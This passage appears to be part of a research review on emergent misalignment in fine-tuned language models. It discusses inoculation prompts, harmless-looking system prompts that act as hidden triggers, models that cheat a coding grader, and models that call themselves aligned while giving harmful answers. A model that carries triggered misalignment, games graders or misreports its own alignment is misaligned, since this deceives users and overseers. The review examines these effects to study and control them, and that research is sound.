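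The neutral facts avoid this ambiguity because the original model is almost never misaligned when given them, so nearly all of the 22.6% must come from training. This is the clearest evidence in the post that a model can learn broad misalignment that appears under a particular condition. The condition also extends beyond the three training sentences. Five unfamiliar factual statements, one much longer than anything in training, produced misalignment rates of 17.3% to 24.5%, while the original model gave no misaligned answers with any of them. An instruction about writing style left the rate at 0.3%. The author suggests that the model responds to the grammatical form of a factual statement, but a single instruction isn't enough to establish that.

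A rank-one adapter can store such a condition simply. It adds b(a · h) to the output of each matrix it modifies, where h is the incoming activation and a and b are learned vectors. If factual statements in the system prompt raise a · h, they strengthen a change that is otherwise weak. Measuring a · h with and without a triggering prompt would test this. Larger adapters can store more complicated conditions, so their mechanism might differ.

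The author recommends an inoculation prompt that honestly describes the bad behaviour, because an attacker gains nothing new from a sentence that also corrupts the original model. That advice is sensible for this model, but the claim that only similar evil sentences trigger the model is less well supported. The author tried only two of the unfamiliar prompts on the evil-prompt model, and harmless system prompts did trigger the GPT-4.1 models that Dubiński and colleagues had inoculated with the same sentence.

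The post's other main finding, from a regression comparing meaningful and meaningless prompts, is that a prompt's meaning had almost no effect on the internal signature after the author adjusted for how much the prompt suppressed misaligned behaviour. The intervals are narrow, but they are based on only three kinds of training prompt, and the readings come from models with no prompt restored. The author preregistered this analysis and the behavioural comparison, but added the internal readings with restored prompts and the unfamiliar factual statements after seeing data. All the results come from one small model and one dataset.

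### Predicting which prompts bring the behaviour back

If harmless sentences can act as triggers, we can't tell whether a prompt is a trigger just by reading it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's internal state identifies triggers better than the prompt's text does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on five datasets of harmful advice, always with the evil-assistant prompt. The 7B models were misaligned 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The researchers then tested 18 system prompts, from requests for bad advice to ordinary professional roles.

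For each test prompt t, they recorded the activation h(q, t) at the last token before the answer and compared it with μ, the average activation at that position across the inoculated training examples:

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

They measured misalignment with separate questions and correlated its rate with the similarity score across prompts. For comparison, they also measured each test prompt's similarity to the training prompt with a separate text-embedding model. The table gives rank correlations averaged over datasets. It includes a second experiment, in which the models learned to write foreign-language answers in capital letters and the inoculation prompt was about capital letters.

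| Behaviour | Model | Correlation with hidden-state similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity predicts misalignment reasonably well but fails for capitals, where prompts that call for the style of a public announcement can matter more than the word "capitalize". The best layer for predicting misalignment was 16 of 28 in the 7B model and 32 of 48 in the 14B model. For capitals, it was 27 of 28 and 47 of 48. Kwon and colleagues interpret this as a difference between an abstract, character-like behaviour and a surface format that is determined near the model's output.

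The capitals result is less informative because it comes from a late layer. Just before the answer, the last layers mostly represent the next token, so a model about to write a capital letter will resemble its average state before writing capitals in training, whatever led it to write them. The layer-16 result is more interesting because the model is further from choosing a word at that layer.

The advantage over text similarity may also be somewhat inflated, because the group chose the layer with the highest correlation in a sweep, while the text measure had no comparable setting to tune. According to a caption, the sweep used held-out prompts, which would reduce the problem, but the description of the selection procedure leaves this out.

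A larger problem is that Kwon and colleagues correlated similarity with the inoculated model's total misalignment, without subtracting the original model's misalignment under the same prompt. A request for bad advice puts a model in a state resembling the evil training context, but it also makes the original model misbehave, so some of the correlation could come from ordinary obedience. Correlating similarity with the misalignment beyond the original model's would test whether similarity predicts the return of something learned in training. The study is also correlational, as they acknowledge. To show that the internal state brings the behaviour back, an experimenter would have to move a harmless prompt's activation towards the training average and see whether misalignment follows.

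### Distance from the default persona

Kwon and colleagues take the training prompt as given and ask which other prompts revive the behaviour. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ask which training prompts confine a behaviour. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context, along with local personas tied to particular prompts. In their account, training in a context close to the default changes the default persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training in a distant context mostly changes a local persona, so the behaviour stays in that context.

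They measure how narrowly a behaviour generalises as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

leaving out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. If a model shows it 80% of the time under its training prompt and 20% elsewhere, its narrowness is 60 points.

The group fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. Before training, they measured the cosine distance between each prompt's average activation on web text and that of the default context. Greater distance went with greater narrowness, with mean correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract has "similarity" where the results concern distance.)

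They also identified which parts of the context the learned behaviour depends on by replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at certain tokens with the original model's as it read a prompt. Narrow behaviours weakened more when the replacement was at the system prompt, and broad ones when it was at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Those markers are the same in every conversation, so a change that depends on them can easily affect other contexts.

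Training a model to behave under a prompt more as it does by default also made what it later learned under that prompt generalise more broadly. The group first used generic web text to train Qwen3-4B to answer under a playful-mentor prompt as it would by default, then taught it a behaviour under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Making the mentor imitate other personas produced part of the same effect, so closeness to the default probably doesn't explain all of it.

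A simpler account, without a hierarchy, could explain much of this: a behaviour may spread to any context whose activations resemble those in training, as the results of Kwon and colleagues suggest. A default-like training prompt will resemble most ordinary test prompts, so a behaviour learned there will look broad. Comparing the training prompt's distance from the default with its average distance from the test prompts would help to tell the two accounts apart. The token-replacement result favours a shared component, since resemblance between contexts doesn't by itself predict a greater role for the assistant markers.

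The hierarchy model fits the six-model study fairly well. Narrowness, the bad-advice score with the training prompt minus the score without it, is 0.787 − 0.048 = 0.739 for the evil prompt and 0.772 − 0.473 = 0.299 for the neutral facts. The model predicts greater narrowness for the evil prompt because an evil assistant is presumably much further from the default persona than an assistant whose system prompt mentions a trivial fact. The evil prompt would then protect partly because it is far from the default persona and partly because it explains the bad answers.

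Remoteness didn't protect reliably in reinforcement learning, however. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems whose grader it could cheat. After training with a prompt that encouraged cheating, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of its answers under four other prompts, compared with 42% to 55% after ordinary training. A penalty for changing the model's answers in its default context reduced cheating to at most 0.2% and kept most of the accuracy gain.

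Educational frames are harder to fit into the hierarchy model. Lu and colleagues found that a teacher is close to the default assistant, so a behaviour learned in a classroom context should spread widely. The habit of writing insecure code does spread, as Tan and colleagues found, but broad misalignment mostly doesn't. The hierarchy model predicts how far a behaviour spreads, but it doesn't explain why the educational request makes the same code a sign of helpfulness instead of malice. Zhao and colleagues didn't test emergent misalignment, and they leave open whether their results extend to contexts that a user's request implies.

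## Telling character from format, style and subject matter

A shift between two models shows that training changed something, but it takes further work to find out whether it changed the model's character. In the six-model comparison, training on correct medical advice moved the model about 61% as far along the supposed misalignment direction as training on bad advice did, yet its answers were no more misaligned than the original model's. Other tools also pick up format and style. Many chat-only crosscoder latents are active mainly on template markers. Most of the latents that Vetter and colleagues saw rise in misaligned models concern conversation structure or particular tokens, and even Nadaf's persona core overlaps with style far more than expected by chance.

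### How a small change hides behind a large one

Topic, tone and response format can each shift a model's activations. Fine-tuning can also shift them by a constant offset, in effect adding the same vector at every token, whatever the text is about.

Suppose training on bad financial advice adds 5 along a finance direction at every token, and adds 1 along a malice direction only where somebody asks for advice. If a tenth of the test tokens come from such requests, the average shift is (5, 0.1), and its cosine with the malice direction is 0.02. A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine nearly as large. The average shift therefore almost hides a real change of character that would matter to anyone who asked the model for advice. Testing only on requests for advice gives (5, 1) and a cosine of 0.20. A control model trained on good financial advice has the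 same finance shift, so subtracting its shift leaves (0, 1). The same subtraction also helps when a malice vector partly encodes the subject matter, which can make harmless training look malicious, as in the earlier medical example.

Measurements on weights suggest that the shared part really is this large. In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six coding models separately on secure and vulnerable solutions to the same programming tasks. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get a "task vector" for each kind of code. With ordinary fine-tuning, the secure and vulnerable task vectors had cosines of 0.33 to 0.77. If two changes are equally long and have a cosine of c, the part they share accounts for (1 + c) ÷ 2 of each one's squared length. If so, 67% to 88% of the weight change, measured by squared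 length, was the same for secure and vulnerable code.

The group also tried a training method that concentrates on the tokens where the two solutions differ. The cosine then became clearly negative in four of the six models, reaching −0.73, and was about zero in the other two. (Some of this reversal probably comes with the method, which trains one model to prefer the answer that the other learns to reject.)

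None of this shows in the models' answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. They scored eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and anti-human sentiment, on 3,202 test items, excluding items from the subject each model had trained on. The controls' misalignment shifts were near zero. A domain-matched control can therefore seem unnecessary to someone who only samples answers, even though it can account for most of the change in the weights and activations.

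Matching the control's subject matter may not be enough, though. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates a prompt's topic from its task, and reports that misalignment usually transfers best when the test task matches the training task, while changing the topic mattered less. A control trained on medical essays would be a poor match for a model trained on short medical answers.

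Confirming that a model's character has changed also doesn't show which character it has moved to. Domingues and colleagues found that models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly across the eight behaviours. Asking the model is unreliable. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes fine-tuned models that often produce harmful answers, yet report being aligned AI systems and reject their own harmful outputs when shown them.

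### Traces of the training topic

A constant offset is easy to read once someone looks for it. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on text that had nothing to do with the training data. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pre-training text through both models, recorded the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences at each position j:

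δ_j = average over texts of (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

They interpreted these vectors in two main ways. The first was Patchscope. They gave the model a short prompt of repeated word pairs ("man → man", "hello → hello"), replaced the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ_j, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. In the second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding δ_j at every token while it answered everyday requests.

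For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope's leading tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the same model and asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling your return. They tested 33 fine-tuned models in all. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. A grading model classified between 20% and 80% of the leading tokens as relevant to the training subject.

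To check that they were not just reading in what they already knew, the researchers gave the traces to an auditing agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Other agents could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models. A grader given the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5, where 2 means the agent found the broad aim of the fine-tuning.

| Agent | Queries to the models | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
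|---|---|---|---|
| With traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces are clearly informative, but for the misaligned models an agent could earn a grade of 2 by identifying either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. Writing "this model has trained on medical text" would have been enough. From the traces alone, the agent reliably recognised misaligned data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched this trace-based method in blind grading, so that result may also partly reflect how well both methods recover a subject.

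The trace is still readable when the diff also includes a much larger change. For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers used the base model for comparison instead of the original chat model, so the difference also included everything chat training had changed. The agent did about as well as before. How much a change stands out in a diff therefore depends partly on how narrow and recent the training was, and is a poor guide to how much the change matters.

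### Overfitting or disposition

Minder and his co-authors suspect that the offset is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking words a little more likely everywhere. This would make its predictions worse on other text, but training contains none, so nothing discourages it.

They tested this by returning the component along the trace to its original level. With d as the trace vector scaled to length one, the intervention is

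h′ = h_ft − ((h_ft − h_base) · d) d

Unlike projecting out d, subtracting only the offset that fine-tuning added leaves in place whatever the original model already had along d. The group tried this on three small models fine-tuned on false facts. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three, so the offset had been helping the models predict those documents. Loss on ordinary web text fell in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests the offset had made their predictions on that text worse. In Gemma it rose slightly, by about as much as it did for unrelated directions.

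Those unrelated directions make a better baseline than the usual random vectors. A random vector may point in a direction that barely affects later layers, which would make any real direction look special by comparison. Each unrelated direction was the difference between the base model's activations at two random token positions, so it probably lies in a part of the space the model uses. Nadaf's random four-dimensional subspaces lacked that property.

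Mixing in unrelated data provides the best evidence that the trace and the learned content are distinct. The group kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 pieces of web text. Adding 4,000 pieces weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In the Qwen and Gemma models, most of the belief in the false facts survived even though the trace had faded. The result was less clear in Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace disappeared with the first 4,000 pieces but the false beliefs weakened too.

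So a model trained on a false fact can keep most of what it learned while losing most of the trace, though a disposition might behave differently. The researchers report that broad chat tuning leaves little or no trace of this kind, and they warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training. That warning applies to nearly all the models in the literature on framed data.

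A faded trace doesn't show that the model's character is unchanged either. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat left it misaligned only under certain conditions. Mixing might similarly remove the offset on neutral text but leave a change that neutral text doesn't trigger.

Framed datasets are especially likely to leave traces because the frame often recurs in every example. How much this matters depends on where the frame appears. If the loss covers only the response, the model learns to write phrases from the response but not sentences that appear only in the prompt.

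### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

In the preprint *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) put the frame in the text that the model learns to produce. Enkhbayar trained Llama-3.2-3B on a mix of clean code and vulnerable code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other versions were trained on the same kind of vulnerable code without warnings, on prose about vulnerabilities, on passing references to them in fiction and news, or on extra-clean code. Enkhbayar then asked each model to write functions that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries.

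| Training text | Vulnerable outputs | Equivalent count out of 30 | Outputs with the warning format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% | 5 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code, unmarked | 83.3% | 25 | 0% |
| Vulnerable code with warnings | 76.7% | 23 | 100% |
| Prose about vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 10 | 12% |
| Passing references | 23.3% | 7 | 0% |
| Extra-clean code | 10.0% | 3 | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that a warning provides essentially no protection, since 76.7% and 83.3% are statistically indistinguishable. How much weight that can bear depends on the number of outputs, which the paper doesn't give. Every rate for vulnerable outputs is a whole number of thirtieths, so 30 outputs per condition would fit. The standard error of the difference would then be

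√(0.833 × 0.167 ÷ 30 + 0.767 × 0.233 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.103

and a 95% interval around the observed 6.7 points would run from about −14 to +27. In other words, the warnings could have cut the rate by 27 points or raised it by 14. (The 12% in the last column doesn't fit 30 outputs, but 7 out of 60 rounds to it. With 60 outputs per condition, the interval would be about −8 to +21.) A moderate benefit from warnings is therefore compatible with these data.

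The more basic finding holds at either sample size. A model trained on code marked with warnings writes vulnerable code far more often than the original model or one trained on clean code, so the warnings did not teach it to avoid writing such code.

The last column of the table is the most revealing. All the outputs of the warning-trained model carried the warning format, but only 76.7% contained the vulnerability. In nearly a quarter of its outputs, the model put a warning on code that lacked the flaw Enkhbayar was looking for, though the code may have had some other flaw. A model that understood the warning as a comment on the code would presumably do this less often. This model seems to have learned a surface template, with a warning in one slot and code in the other.

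Enkhbayar uses a sparse autoencoder to explain the result, arguing that the same latents represent both describing a vulnerability and writing one. A latent associated with code execution reached activations of 150 to 180 when the model generated vulnerable code, whether marked or unmarked, compared with less than 20 for secure code. A linear probe trained on the unmarked outputs also classified the marked ones as vulnerable.

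This analysis uses Gemma-2-2B, but the behavioural results come from Llama. It also compares three kinds of text, not a model before and after training, so it cannot identify what training on warnings changed. The shared latent is unsurprising because both kinds of output contain vulnerable code. The same latent would presumably be active while a model read a security textbook. To learn about character, a researcher would have to run Llama before and after the warning training, on prompts unrelated to code, and compare the results with those from the model trained on clean code.

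Enkhbayar also set some of these latents to zero. Doing this during fine-tuning reduced vulnerable outputs to 0%, while doing it only during generation left them at 88%. As with Nadaf's projection, which also eliminated the narrow habit, the training-time result may just mean that the intervention stopped the model from learning to write vulnerable code.

### Warning frames and educational frames

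This result mostly agrees with the one from the educational version of the insecure-code dataset, since models trained on educational requests also go on writing insecure code. The educational frame does prevent most of the *broad* misalignment. Enkhbayar didn't measure broad misalignment, so a warning might or might not have the same effect.

An educational request gives a helpful assistant a reason to write flawed code. The warning identifies the code as bad but doesn't explain why the assistant is offering it to someone who wanted a working database query. On the explaining-away account, the educational request should therefore do more to protect the model's character.

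Where the frame appears also matters. An experimenter can remove a classroom frame at test time by leaving it out of the user's request. The warning-trained model writes its own warning, so the frame returns every time, along with whatever the model learned to do after a warning. Its 76.7% vulnerability rate is more like that of an educational model with the classroom request restored than that of one answering a plain request. A useful experiment would force the model to begin its answer without the warning and see whether the rate drops.

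The results might also differ because Llama-3.2-3B is much smaller than GPT-4.1. Nadaf found that educational framing did not reduce misalignment even in a 14B model. A fair comparison would fine-tune the same model on the same code with each frame, and test for broad misalignment as well as vulnerabilities.

### What ordinary fine-tuning moves

Judging whether a shift after framed training is unusual requires knowing what ordinary training does. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on one ordinary task: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, or calling software tools. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples, and tool calling had 50. Chopra compared activations on held-out examples before and after training, both directly and after passing them through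 a fixed SAE with 262,000 latents.

| Task | Cosine of activations, layer 22 | Cosine of SAE latents, layer 7 | Cosine of SAE latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged while the latents change a great deal, which can happen if activations have a large component that hardly varies. For example, if an activation of (10, 2, 0) becomes (10, 0, 2), the cosine between them is 100 ÷ 104 ≈ 0.96. An SAE subtracts a learned offset before encoding. If that removes the 10, the remaining vectors are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and their cosine is zero. A cosine of 0.96 between raw activations is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning left a model's character unchanged. Learning to compare sentences was enough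 to produce a cosine of 0.56 between latents, so that figure doesn't suggest that the model's character changed either.

To find out which latents were involved, Chopra identified the main directions along which activations had changed, pushed the original model's activations along them, and had a language model sort the latents that switched on or off. At layer 22, code latents were the largest group for both sentence inference (40%, or four of ten) and mathematics (25%, or five of twenty), although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. It may be, but these counts are small. The taxonomy's "persona" group also includes greetings, apologies and hedging, so the number of persona latents doesn't measure malice or honesty.

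Chopra's claim that refusal training is unusual in affecting early layers is even weaker. It rests on a count of 30 switched latents at layer 7 against 10 at layer 22, but the method lists ten latents for every direction it flags as an outlier, so the counts only mean that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table are evidence against the claim, since they show that refusal training changed the latents much more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other tasks did.

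Chopra subtracts the average shift before looking for the main directions, whereas the activation-difference traces consist only of the average shift, so each method misses what the other measures. A change of character that affected all text equally would show up in the average, and one that appeared only under a particular frame would show up mostly in the variation around it. A researcher studying a model fine-tuned on framed data would want to use both methods.

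### Which layers learn

Kwon and colleagues found that a middle layer best predicted misalignment and a layer near the end best predicted capital letters, which suggests that character and format might be separable by depth. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by controlling which layers could learn. They fine-tuned five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families on unsafe medical or sports advice, then measured unsafe answers on that subject and on others such as cooking and home repairs.

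They first converted each rate with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which expresses a percentage as a position on the normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. After this conversion, the rates fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

For a given pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit the results across models, learning rates and amounts of training. In Qwen2.5-14B, changing the adapter's rank or the penalty on large weights altered the slope β by at most 0.13. These settings mostly move a model along the line, so they reduce the spread of unsafe advice only by making the model learn less of it.

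Restricting training to three consecutive layers changed the slope, β. For medical advice spreading to home repairs, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

The benefit of training late layers instead of early ones depends on how well the model has learned the behaviour. With an invented intercept of α = −1 for both kinds of training, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 36% of the time after early-layer training and 26% after late-layer training. If it gave unsafe medical advice 97.7% of the time, those figures would be 60% and 40%. At 50% there would be no difference, and below 50% late-layer training would lead to more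 unsafe repair advice than early-layer training.

Two of the group's other results don't fit a simple split in which early layers learn character and late layers learn habits. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers learned it. Steering was most effective in the middle layers, with no consistent relation between depth and how far the unsafe behaviour spread. The study also measures only unsafe advice across subjects, which is narrower than a general change of character. A model that has learned to recommend risky shortcuts might do so for wiring as readily as for medicine without becoming power-seeking.

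When fine-tuning changes only the last three layers, all earlier activations stay the same on any given text. A persona vector at a middle layer would then show no shift, even though the model gives unsafe advice in the subject it was fine-tuned on and, less often, in others. Most of the layers used for persona measurements are middle ones. The problem is less extreme with ordinary adapters, which modify all layers, but a null result at one layer is still little evidence about the layers after it.

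### Controls

No single control deals with all these errors. For instance, a domain-matched model can remove the effect of subject matter but not the effect of a tone found only in bad advice. In the table, "the six-model comparison" refers to the August 2026 forum post on bad medical advice.

| Control | Error it excludes | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text under two frames | Differences between the responses themselves | Giordani; Nadaf; Grant and colleagues; the six-model comparison |
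| Domain-matched fine-tune | Subject matter, answer format and the general effect of fine-tuning | Vetter and colleagues; Drake and Eberstadt; Costa and Vicente; the six-model comparison; Wang, Das and colleagues (weights); Domingues and colleagues (behaviour only) |
| Style contrast | Tone and register | Nadaf; Drake and Eberstadt in part, with a sentiment direction |
| Random direction | The effect of any disturbance of that size | Drake and Eberstadt; Moskvoretskii and colleagues; Nadaf; the six-model comparison; Vetter and colleagues and Ustaomeroglu and Qu (random latents); *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* (random activation differences) |
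| Frame restored | A conditional change that looks like prevention | Dubiński and colleagues; Kwon and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; the six-model comparison |
| Untrained model under the same prompt | Plain obedience to the prompt | Dubiński and colleagues; the six-model comparison |
| Causal intervention | A direction that accompanies the behaviour without contributing to it | OpenAI's toxic persona study; Vetter and colleagues; Soligo and colleagues; Ustaomeroglu and Qu; Drake and Eberstadt; Nadaf; Grant and colleagues; the six-model comparison |
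| Several seeds and models | An accident of one training run or one model | Dubiński and colleagues (both, behaviour only); Drake and Eberstadt (repeated runs, mostly one model); Nadaf (three seeds, one model); Vetter and colleagues (four models, one seed); Domingues and colleagues (eight models, one seed); Mukherjee and colleagues (five models, behaviour only) |
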